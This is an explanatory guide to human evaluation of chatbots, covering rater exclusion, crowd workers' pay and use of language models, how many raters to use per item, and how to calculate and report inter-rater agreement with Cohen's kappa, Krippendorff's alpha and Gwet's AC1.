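Many studies remove workers who disagree with the others. The *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* reports deleting every vote by any worker whose votes had a correlation below 0.05 with other workers' votes. Keeping those workers would have raised the standard error, a measure of random uncertainty, by only 10%.

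The risk depends on why the workers disagree. Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 comparisons for harm, under forced choice. In 60 of these, one response is plainly worse and everybody agrees. In the other 40, as in the cleaning example, one response is a refusal and the other gives a safety warning. Eight raters consider the refusal less harmful, but two think withholding the warning is more dangerous and vote that way every time.

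The two raters agree with the majority on 60% of comparisons. Someone clicking at random would agree on about 50%. If the researchers remove everyone below 70% agreement, they remove these two raters along with the random clickers.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the 40 disputed comparisons | 80% to 20% | 100% to 0% |
| Agreement between pairs of raters, all 100 comparisons | 86% | 100% |
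| Majority labels that change | – | None |

The study now looks more reliable, but all its majority labels are the same as before, and it has lost its only evidence that people disagree about missing warnings.

The researchers could have distinguished the two dissenters from random clickers, who get easy comparisons wrong and contradict themselves on repeated ones. The dissenters did neither, and their disagreements all concerned one kind of prompt. A fairer rule removes workers who fail items with an undisputed answer or contradict themselves, using a threshold set before anyone sees the results. Researchers who still want to remove people for low agreement should publish the results with and without those people's ratings.

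### Pay and working conditions

Paying by the task can make a low wage hard to notice. In the chatbot study with the 0.05 rule, workers earned one cent per prompt and took about a minute to complete ten. They therefore earned about $6 an hour and spent about six seconds reading and judging each comparison.

A better way to set pay is to choose an hourly wage and time the task in a pilot. If a comparison takes four minutes and the wage is $16 an hour, each vote costs $1.07. Three raters on each of 100 prompts cost $320, before the platform's fees.

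Huang and colleagues analysed survey answers from 148 US workers on Mechanical Turk. On average, the lowest pay they would accept was $13.72 an hour. Earlier research had put median earnings on the site at $1.77 an hour. Even so, 70% of the workers surveyed said they earned more there than they could elsewhere. The survey did not include people who had stopped using the site.

Higher pay does not always make workers more careful. One worker said that very high pay "cause[s] rushing", because everyone tries to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Researchers can avoid this by reserving places for workers who have already qualified. Workers liked bonuses, but only from requesters they trusted to pay them.

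Workers often complained about having their work rejected. They lost the payment, and their lower approval rate could shut them out of future work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes mass rejections, faulty account suspensions, and bans on family members who shared an internet connection. She started the work in 2015, when an illness meant she had to work from home, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. She later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group. Amazon gave workers about a month's notice that Mechanical Turk was closing.

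Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that the work offered meaningful income and flexible hours. According to The Next Web, she went full time in 2012 after losing her job, so that she could care for her son. An unexplained rejection is serious for people in her position. Researchers can protect workers at little cost by paying for honest work and excluding doubtful votes from the analysis instead of rejecting them.

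How researchers treat workers also affects the data. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of workers said that questions about age led them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said this of gender, so a claim that raters were balanced by age and gender may be less reliable than it appears. Harmlessness ratings also expose workers to offensive material. About a fifth of workers said they had answered questions about such content untruthfully, and nearly a third wanted warnings that named the specific type. Researchers should give that warning before a worker accepts the task, and let workers leave without losing pay for completed work.

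### Workers who use a chatbot to do the task

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) studied a similar task with 168 Prolific workers. Prolific's *LLM use in research* puts language model use in a study of this kind at around 30%, but notes that the task was chosen to make AI use attractive. These figures are a poor guide to model use in rating tasks, where a vote takes one click.

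Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They looked for workers who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using a language model. These checks flagged 8% of workers on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Every worker had an approval rate above 98%, so filtering by approval rate had not kept the flagged workers out.

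The newest and by far the largest body of evidence suggests that workers on Prolific rarely use ChatGPT to complete studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their Prolific records. The workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over time.

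That 1% could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also regularly used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

Three further findings matter for rating studies:

- The busiest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A cap per worker therefore limits the damage that any one of them can do.
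- About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions.
- Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions. They paid for all 60 in which the instructions were known to forbid AI and a payment decision had been made.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers reported seeing responses from a language model. The sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like writing style, which researchers can't look for when raters only vote for A or B.

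Votes that workers copy from a language model are most harmful when researchers use them to check an LLM judge. Suppose the judge matches 70% of human votes, and the copied votes come from a model that always agrees with the judge. If 1% of votes are copied, the judge would appear to match 70.3%. At 8% copied, the figure would be 72.4%. At 84%, it would be about 95%, because the researchers would mostly be comparing the judge with another language model.

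Asking workers not to use AI is a sensible first step. Xu and Malkin made this request to 50 Prolific workers but not to another 50. None of the workers they asked were flagged, compared with four of the others, though the numbers are too small to prove that the request worked. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful, as at least 27.5% of workers may still have used a language model and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

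Researchers can ask workers for a one-sentence reason on a few comparisons and record whether they paste it in, provided workers are told beforehand. Researchers should not treat every switch to another browser tab as cheating, especially if the instructions allow workers to look up facts.

### How many raters per item

The total number of votes comes first. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule of thumb for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

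decisive votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (preference margin)²

The preference margin is how far a system's win rate among decisive votes is from 50%. A system that wins 60% has a margin of 0.10 and needs about 263 votes, while one that wins 56% needs about 731. The paper suggests estimating the margin in a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, but a pilot of 50 has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a result of 56% could easily come from two equal systems. It is safer to use the smallest margin that would matter in practice. These counts also assume that votes are independent. If each worker casts 20 votes with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the system that wins 56% needs about 1,425 votes instead of 731.

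The researcher must then decide whether to use those votes on more prompts or on more raters per prompt. The example below assumes 900 votes, of which System X wins 60% on average. Its share varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The last column is for a prompt on which 70% of all possible raters would prefer the same response.

| Raters per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of X's win rate | Chance that the majority label matches the 70% |
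|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.6 points | 70% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.9 points | 78% |
| 9 | 100 | 2.5 points | 90% |

Using one rater per prompt gives the most precise win rate, because every vote covers a new prompt. But it gives the least reliable label for any single prompt, and the researcher cannot see whether raters disagree.

Published advice on how many raters to use per item conflicts, largely because studies differ in what they measure. Riley and colleagues wanted a stable ranking of translation systems and recommend one rating per item, although they warn that other tasks may differ. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a Mechanical Turk study of explanations for what parts of a neural network respond to, required judgments of individual images. For most budgets, two raters per image gave the lowest error, or one if the researchers combined the vote with a model's prediction.

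Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, favour many more raters per item. They simulated studies based on five sets of human ratings, including judgments of toxic comments and chatbot safety. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the benefit of extra raters depends on the measure. They help capture the range of opinion, but adding items helps most if the aim is to match the majority label.

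The simulations tested how closely a model reproduced human labels, which is more like checking an LLM judge than asking people which of two chatbots they prefer. The 1,000 ratings may also be too few to distinguish two nearly equal systems.

For a simple comparison of two chatbots, a researcher with 1,000 votes could have one person rate each of 700 prompts and three people rate each of another 100. Using single ratings for most prompts makes the win rate more precise, while the prompts with three ratings let the researcher measure agreement. Three raters per item is a low minimum for checking an LLM judge against majority labels, since in the example above more than one label in five would still be wrong. A study of how opinions differ needs more than ten raters per item.

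## Calculating agreement between raters

When two or more raters vote on the same comparison, researchers can count how often they give the same answer. But raters who click at random also agree sometimes, and they agree very often if nearly all their votes are ties. Statisticians have proposed several corrections for this chance agreement. On harmlessness ratings, agreement can look poor under one correction and excellent under another.

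Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each cell in these invented tables is a number of comparisons.

| Helpfulness | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 35 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Rater 1: B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

| Harmlessness | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
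|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 1: B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 1: tie | 2 | 2 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 94 | 100 |

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which both raters gave the same answer. These comparisons lie on the diagonal of each table:

- Helpfulness: (35 + 25 + 10) / 100 = 0.70
- Harmlessness: (1 + 1 + 90) / 100 = 0.92

Raw agreement has two meanings when there are three or more raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the share of items on which all raters agree, while other researchers use the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters are unanimous on 60 of 100 comparisons and split 2–1 on the other 40, raw agreement is 60% by the first definition and 73% by the second, because one of the three pairs still agrees in a 2–1 split. The pairwise figure is easier to compare across studies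 with different numbers of raters, since unanimity becomes rarer as raters are added.

### Cohen's kappa, for two raters

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters exceed the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the expected agreement, imagine that each rater keeps the same totals but hands out the votes at random. On helpfulness, each rater chose A 45% of the time, so both would choose A on 0.45 × 0.45 of the comparisons. Adding the same product for B and for ties gives:

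- Expected agreement = 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365
- κ = (0.70 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.335 / 0.635 = 0.53

Luck would produce 36.5% agreement, which leaves 63.5 percentage points to gain. The raters gained 33.5 of them, or a little over half. The steps for harmlessness are the same:

- Expected agreement = 0.03² + 0.03² + 0.94² = 0.8854
- κ = (0.92 − 0.8854) / (1 − 0.8854) = 0.0346 / 0.1146 = 0.30

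A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed only as often as expected by chance. Kappa is negative when they agree less often than that.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, for crowds

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every comparison. In a crowdsourced study, "Rater 1" is usually a different person from one comparison to the next, so it makes little sense to calculate that rater's personal totals. Fleiss' kappa pools everybody's votes instead. For each comparison, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of raters who agree:

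share of agreeing pairs = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1) + t(t − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Here a, b and t are the numbers of votes for A, B and a tie, and n is the number of raters. With three raters, a unanimous vote scores 1, a 2–1 vote scores 1/3, and a three-way split scores 0. The average of these scores is the raw agreement. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all votes. Fleiss' kappa is then calculated from the raw and expected agreement in the same way as Cohen's. In the example with 60 unanimous votes and 40 split 2–1, if 45% of all votes were for A, 35% for B and 20% for a tie, Fleiss' kappa would be (0.733 − 0.365) / 0.635 = 0.58.

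In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists, Artstein and Poesio argue that pooled measures are the right ones for testing reliability. Researchers want to know whether other raters would produce the same labels, not how two particular people tend to label. In practice, pooled and unpooled measures usually give similar results.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of votes on every comparison. Krippendorff's alpha does not, which makes it useful when workers skip items or leave early. It is based on disagreement:

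α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the steps for calculating alpha. The observed disagreement is the average distance between two votes on the same comparison, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between two votes drawn from the whole pool. If the answers have no order, the distance is 0 for two identical votes and 1 for two different ones. Comparisons count in proportion to their number of votes, and those with only one vote are excluded.

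The harmlessness table contains 200 votes, of which 6 are for A, 6 for B and 188 for a tie:

- Observed disagreement = 8 / 100 = 0.08
- Expected disagreement = 1 − (6 × 5 + 6 × 5 + 188 × 187) / (200 × 199) = 0.1152
- α = 1 − 0.08 / 0.1152 = 0.31

For helpfulness, alpha is 0.53. Both alpha values are almost the same as kappa. Alpha differs slightly from Cohen's kappa because it pools the two raters' totals and makes a small adjustment for sample size, but the difference rarely matters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, is therefore not quite right to call them mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete data.

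If raters can answer "cannot tell", the researcher can treat those answers as missing votes when calculating alpha. They should then report how many there were, since alpha will cover only the comparisons that raters felt able to judge.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for cases like the harmlessness table, in which raw agreement is high and kappa is low. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the version for any number of answers, which for A, B and a tie is:

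expected agreement = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + t(1 − t)] / (3 − 1)

This time a, b and t are shares of all votes, and the 3 is the number of possible answers.

- Helpfulness: expected agreement = (0.2475 + 0.2275 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.3175, so AC1 = (0.70 − 0.3175) / 0.6825 = 0.56
- Harmlessness: expected agreement = (0.0291 + 0.0291 + 0.0564) / 2 = 0.0573, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.0573) / 0.9427 = 0.92

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the formula. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest, and that chance agreement can arise only from the guesses. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so he estimates it from their votes, inferring more guessing when the votes are spread more evenly across the categories. The harmlessness votes are lopsided, so AC1 puts chance agreement at 6%, whereas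 kappa puts it at 89%.

| Measure | Raters | Missing votes | Ordered scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or many in pairs | Yes, using the pairs that exist | No credit for near misses |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | No | Yes, in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, same number per comparison | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any number | Yes | Yes, in a version called AC2 |

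### Graded preferences, and ties as a midpoint

Raters may use a graded scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". If one rater chooses "A slightly better" and the other "A much better", they nearly agree, but the measures above would treat them like two raters at opposite ends of the scale. Weighted kappa and the versions of alpha for ordered data penalize small disagreements less than large ones.

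With quadratic weights, researchers number the answers and square the distance between two votes. On a five-point scale, answers one step apart have a distance of 1, and the two ends have a distance of 16. Weighted kappa then has the same form as alpha:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance observed / average squared distance expected)

The same method works for three answers if A is −1, a tie is 0 and B is +1. A vote for A and a tie vote are then one step apart, while votes for A and B are two steps apart and count as four times the disagreement. For helpfulness:

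- Observed: 20 comparisons pair a tie with A or B, and 10 pair A with B, so the average is (20 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.60
- Expected: 2 × 0.45 × 0.20 × 1 + 2 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 1 + 2 × 0.45 × 0.35 × 4 = 1.58
- Weighted κ = 1 − 0.60 / 1.58 = 0.62

Quadratic weights raise kappa from 0.53 to 0.62 on the same votes, because two thirds of the disagreements involved a tie and the weights count these much less. Using plain distances instead of squared ones would give 0.58. On harmlessness, quadratic weights raise kappa only from 0.30 to 0.33, because opposite choices were too rare, both in the actual votes and in those expected by chance, for the weights to matter much. In a similar example from Krippendorff, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as evenly spaced quantities.

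Placing a tie halfway between A and B is reasonable if the rater judged the responses about equal. It is harder to defend if some tie votes mean "both are dangerous" or "I have no idea". Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) warned of a related problem in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*. Ordered weights did not suit their criterion with the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target", because the outer labels described opposite failures rather than the two ends of a quality scale. Researchers who do not know what their raters meant by a tie should report the unweighted figure first.

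### Why a dominant tie category lowers kappa

The raters agreed more often on harmlessness than on helpfulness, but kappa was lower for harmlessness (0.30) than for helpfulness (0.53) because more of the agreement on harmlessness could be due to chance. Two raters who each vote for a tie 94% of the time would agree on about 89% of comparisons by chance, so each disagreement takes up a large part of the remaining 11%. If the vote totals stay the same, one more disagreement per 100 comparisons lowers kappa by 0.016 for helpfulness and by 0.087 for harmlessness. If the raters had divided their votes equally among the three answers, 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

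Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is very common, kappa roughly equals the share of one rater's rare votes that the other rater matches. Rater 1 cast six decisive votes on harmlessness, and Rater 2 also cast a decisive vote on two of those comparisons. That share, one third, is close to the kappa of 0.30, which the 90 shared ties hardly affect.

One system winning most comparisons can have the same effect, although researchers can avoid it. Suppose raters must choose between System X and System Y. Both choose X in 90 of 100 comparisons, both choose Y in two, and they split on eight, four each way. If the researcher counts votes by system, kappa is 0.29. If the researcher instead counts the same votes by the labels A and B, with each system assigned to A in half of the comparisons of each kind, both raters choose A in 46 comparisons and B in 46, and kappa is 0.84. The second calculation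 is better when raters don't know which system wrote which response, because somebody clicking at random cannot favour X. The labels must refer to the same response for both raters, even if they saw the pair in a different order. Relabelling doesn't help with ties, because they are still counted as ties.

### Is the low value a fault in kappa?

Defenders of kappa say it is low for a good reason. Artstein and Poesio argue that reliability means the ability to tell categories apart, and that raters who almost always give the same answer can show this ability only on the exceptions. Krippendorff takes the same view of alpha, which is zero when raters cannot distinguish the items. The two raters in the example are not much help to a researcher who wants to know which chatbot responses are more harmful, since they usually disagreed about which ones were harmful.

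AC1 can also be high when raters have no skill at all. Two people who never read the responses and click "tie" 94% of the time, A 3% and B 3% would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.88, not far below the 0.92 of the raters in the table. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which two raters each label 90% of items positive and disagree on 20% of items, the most those totals allow. Their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11. This happens because, for two categories, Gwet's estimate of lucky agreement equals the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*.

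Critics reply that kappa greatly overestimates how often raters agree by luck. If two raters compare two harmless soup recipes and both vote for a tie, they agree because the answer is obvious. Kappa's estimate of 89% would be correct only if raters voted regardless of what the responses said. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, makes this objection and accepts that some agreements are lucky, but certainly not all.

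*Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) adds evidence from a controlled experiment and a simulation. People presumably guess more when a task is hard, so estimates of chance agreement should rise with difficulty. The estimate in AC1 did rise, but the one in Krippendorff's alpha fell. Feng and Zhao conclude that alpha's correction mostly reflects how lopsided the votes are. They also defend using raw agreement for easy tasks, where there is little chance agreement to remove.

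*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports an example of this problem. Two annotators checked samples of the study's data and judged the great majority correct. Raw agreement and AC1 were high throughout, but kappa was exactly 0 on some samples because one annotator had given the same answer every time. If both had given that answer every time, kappa would have been undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero.

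The critics are right that a low kappa does not show that raters were guessing, and most of the 90 shared ties may be sound. But AC1 is not necessarily a better test of the raters, because the table looks much the same whether they read carefully or clicked "tie" by habit. The choice of statistic should depend on how researchers will use the votes. A raw agreement of 92% is relevant evidence that most pairs show no difference in harm, provided other checks show that raters were paying attention. Researchers who want to train a reward model on the decisive votes, or to test whether an LLM judge can spot the worse response, need raters who agree on the pairs that are not ties, and a kappa of 0.30 suggests that these raters do not.

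Improving the sample can help more than changing the agreement formula. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's recommendation that each answer be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If answer A receives 3% of the votes, that takes more than 5,500 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each answer needs about 22% of the votes. Researchers can get closer to this threshold by adding prompts on which the systems are likely to differ in harmfulness. They should report agreement on those prompts separately, because they don't represent what users normally ask.

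### Harm ratings of eight models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, report raw agreement, alpha and AC2 side by side. They gave eight models 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, half of them containing images. Trained annotators rated each response on its own, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and produced 82,256 ratings. These are scores and not comparisons, but the lowest score dominates in the way that ties do in the harmlessness example. Five of the eight models show the pattern:

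| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

By AC2, annotators agreed least about Pixtral 12B. By alpha, they agreed much more about Pixtral than about GPT-5 or either Claude model.

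The most useful comparison is between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each received the lowest score 81% of the time, so a dominant category alone cannot explain why alpha is 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude. Of the remaining scores, 57% were "mildly harmful" for Claude, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, whose harmful responses more often received severe scores. Annotators apparently agreed about which GPT-4o responses were harmful, but not about which Claude responses deserved a 2 instead of a 1. Ford and colleagues also found that most disagreements about the Claude models were between neighbouring scores. Readers who saw only alpha might have thought that annotators disagreed widely about Claude, but reporting AC2 alone would have hidden the difference between the two models.

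*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first four models, attributed the low agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its frequent refusals. This is doubtful because, in the later paper, annotators marked 63% of GPT-4o's ratings as standard refusals but only 13% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's, and GPT-4o had the highest alpha of any model.

The exact agreement figures are hard to interpret because Ford and colleagues do not define them. They can't be pairwise agreement on the five-point scale. If 89% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings are in one category, and each response has about the same number of ratings, two ratings of a response can differ at most 21% of the time, so pairwise agreement could not be as low as 64%. The researchers may have counted only unanimous scores, or treated refusals as a sixth category.

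### Confidence intervals and words like "moderate"

All of these figures are estimates from a sample. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.66 for kappa on helpfulness. The interval for harmlessness is wider, at −0.05 to 0.66, because only ten of its 100 comparisons contain a decisive vote. The helpfulness interval is also based on 100 comparisons.

Researchers can also obtain an interval by bootstrapping, which is the standard method for alpha. They draw 100 comparisons at random from their original 100, allowing repeats, and calculate alpha. After doing this a few thousand times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. They must draw whole comparisons, with all their votes, rather than single votes. The interval then shows how much alpha depends on the choice of prompts. It doesn't show how alpha would change with different raters.

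Many papers replace the number with a word. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets it out in full:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. Researchers in other fields use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable, while Krippendorff, whom Artstein and Poesio quote, called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

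The labels would be a poor guide even if everyone used the same ones. Agreement on helpfulness is "moderate" by plain kappa and "substantial" with quadratic weights, and its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial". Agreement on harmlessness is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The choice of statistic also changes the label in real data. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, a medical study, two raters made 1,170 decisions with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.89, which is one category higher. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, because the scale was made for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

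High agreement between raters does not guarantee that the data is suitable for training. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a machine could learn from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but struggled with more consistent labels when the disagreements followed a pattern.

### Agreement on decisive votes only

Some researchers leave out every comparison on which either rater voted for a tie. This leaves 70 comparisons in the helpfulness table, and the raters chose the same response in 60 of them. Raw agreement rises from 70% to 86%, and kappa from 0.53 to 0.71. For harmlessness, only two comparisons remain, and the raters agreed on both, so raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1.

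This calculation measures how often the two raters prefer the same response when both see a difference. If they often choose opposite winners, people probably interpret the criterion differently. In the helpfulness example, raters seldom chose opposite winners, and most disagreements were about whether one response was more helpful than the other.

But the calculation leaves out that disagreement. On harmlessness, it removes all eight comparisons that had one decisive vote and one tie. A study could truthfully report perfect agreement among decisive votes even though its raters failed to agree on four out of five comparisons in which anyone saw a difference. The 100% is also nearly worthless as an estimate, since two agreements out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 16%.

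Researchers who report this figure should give the number of comparisons it is based on and show how often raters matched each kind of vote. On helpfulness, Rater 2 matched 78% of Rater 1's votes for A, 71% of the votes for B and 50% of the ties. Ties were the least repeatable answer, but the decisive-only figure of 86% excludes them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises checking kappa for each category as well as overall.

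### What to report

The full vote table is the most useful item to report, because readers can calculate every other measure from it. With two raters and three possible answers, it has nine cells. With three raters, researchers can list how many comparisons had each of the ten possible combinations of votes, such as two for A and one tie. Next to the table, researchers should report raw agreement and one chance-corrected measure with an interval. Alpha is a sensible default for crowdsourced votes, and Cohen's kappa is adequate if the same two people judged everything. Reporting five measures adds little and tempts researchers to emphasise the highest.

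Agreement needs to be calculated separately for each criterion. Combining the two example tables gives agreement on 162 of 200 votes and a kappa of 0.67, which is higher than the kappa for helpfulness (0.53) or harmlessness (0.30). The combined kappa is higher because raters get credit for voting differently on the two questions, which doesn't require them to agree about any response. Granqvist and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for all four criteria combined but between 0.12 and 0.27 for three of them. Combining models can mislead in the same way. Van Doren and Ford reported an overall alpha of about 0.80 for four models, but the values for individual models ranged from 0.28 to 0.94.

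For the two examples, a good summary beneath the vote tables would look like this:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with two votes | 100 | 100 |
| Raw agreement (95% interval) | 70% (60% to 78%) | 92% (85% to 96%) |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted (95% interval) | 0.53 (0.39 to 0.66) | 0.30 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| Same choice when both votes were decisive | 60 of 70 | 2 of 2 |

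The text should add whether raw agreement is pairwise or unanimous, what weights the researchers used, if any, and how they handled "cannot tell" answers. It should also confirm that the figures come from votes cast independently, before any discussion. Raters agree much more often after they talk through their differences, but that agreement is not evidence that another group would reach the same labels.

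## What disagreement between raters means

An agreement figure shows how often raters differ but not why. If two raters disagree about a chatbot's warning about bleach, they may hold different views about harm, or one of them may have clicked without reading. The cause matters because the researcher should discard a careless vote, reword an ambiguous question and keep a real difference of opinion.

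### Five causes and the patterns they leave

| Cause | In the cleaning example | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater clicks without reading | The same person contradicts themselves on repeated comparisons, even easy ones |
| Ambiguous question | One rater counts a missing warning as a harm and another doesn't | Disagreement clusters on certain items, each rater is consistent, and clearer wording reduces it |
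| Lack of knowledge | The rater doesn't know what bleach and ammonia produce | Disagreement clusters on items that require facts, and a reference answer reduces it |
| Differing values | Raters read the question the same way but weigh misuse and accidents differently | The same people take the same side on similar items, sometimes by age or another group, and clearer wording doesn't help |
| No settled preference | The rater sees points on both sides and could go either way | The same person is consistent on easy comparisons but not on close ones, or changes their vote when the wording changes |

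The patterns overlap, and raters who lack knowledge may not disagree. If they all trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident, they will agree on it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives two invented examples of raters who check the same claims twice. One has no medical knowledge and marks a true statement about vitamin D as false both times. The other correctly accepts a statement about Venus the first time, but rejects it the second time because they are tired or distracted. The framework also allows for a rater who differs from the others only on certain items, as someone with different values would. The researchers found evidence of this pattern, and of the three sources of error described earlier, in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

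Most datasets cannot separate the causes. Suppose 100 raters make a forced choice and A wins 60–40. At least three different groups of people could produce that result:

| What the raters think | Expected vote | Same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B | 60–40 | 100% |
| 20 firmly prefer A and 80 see no difference, so they guess | 60–40 | 60% |
| All 100 lean towards A and choose it 60% of the time | 60–40 | 52% |

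*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous votes for A or B show the overall split, but not whether it comes from lasting differences between people or from ties hidden by the forced choice. To find out, researchers must collect more information, for example by offering a tie option, repeating items and recording who cast each vote.

A few raters per item are not enough either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels with three raters per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. Many raters per item and many votes per rater both help. The Community Alignment dataset, collected by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, has at least ten raters on some prompts and a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with six in PRISM, an earlier dataset.

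Statistical methods can try to separate spam from differences between groups of raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces one such method and tests it on simulated raters, because nobody knows what real raters truly think. Some of the simulated raters ignored their own group's view and answered at random.

### How often raters agree in published data

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons, a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Bai and colleagues doubted the sample, partly because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test data. But agreement was no higher in a later study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where 50 Prolific workers judged pairs of responses and matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset 56.1% of the time.

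Agreement is also low in newer datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response separately. The HelpSteer2 figure includes high-disagreement comparisons that the dataset's original release left out.

Zhang and colleagues counted preferences as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, which required each response to have at least one rater who considered it significantly better, the shares were 11% and 15%.

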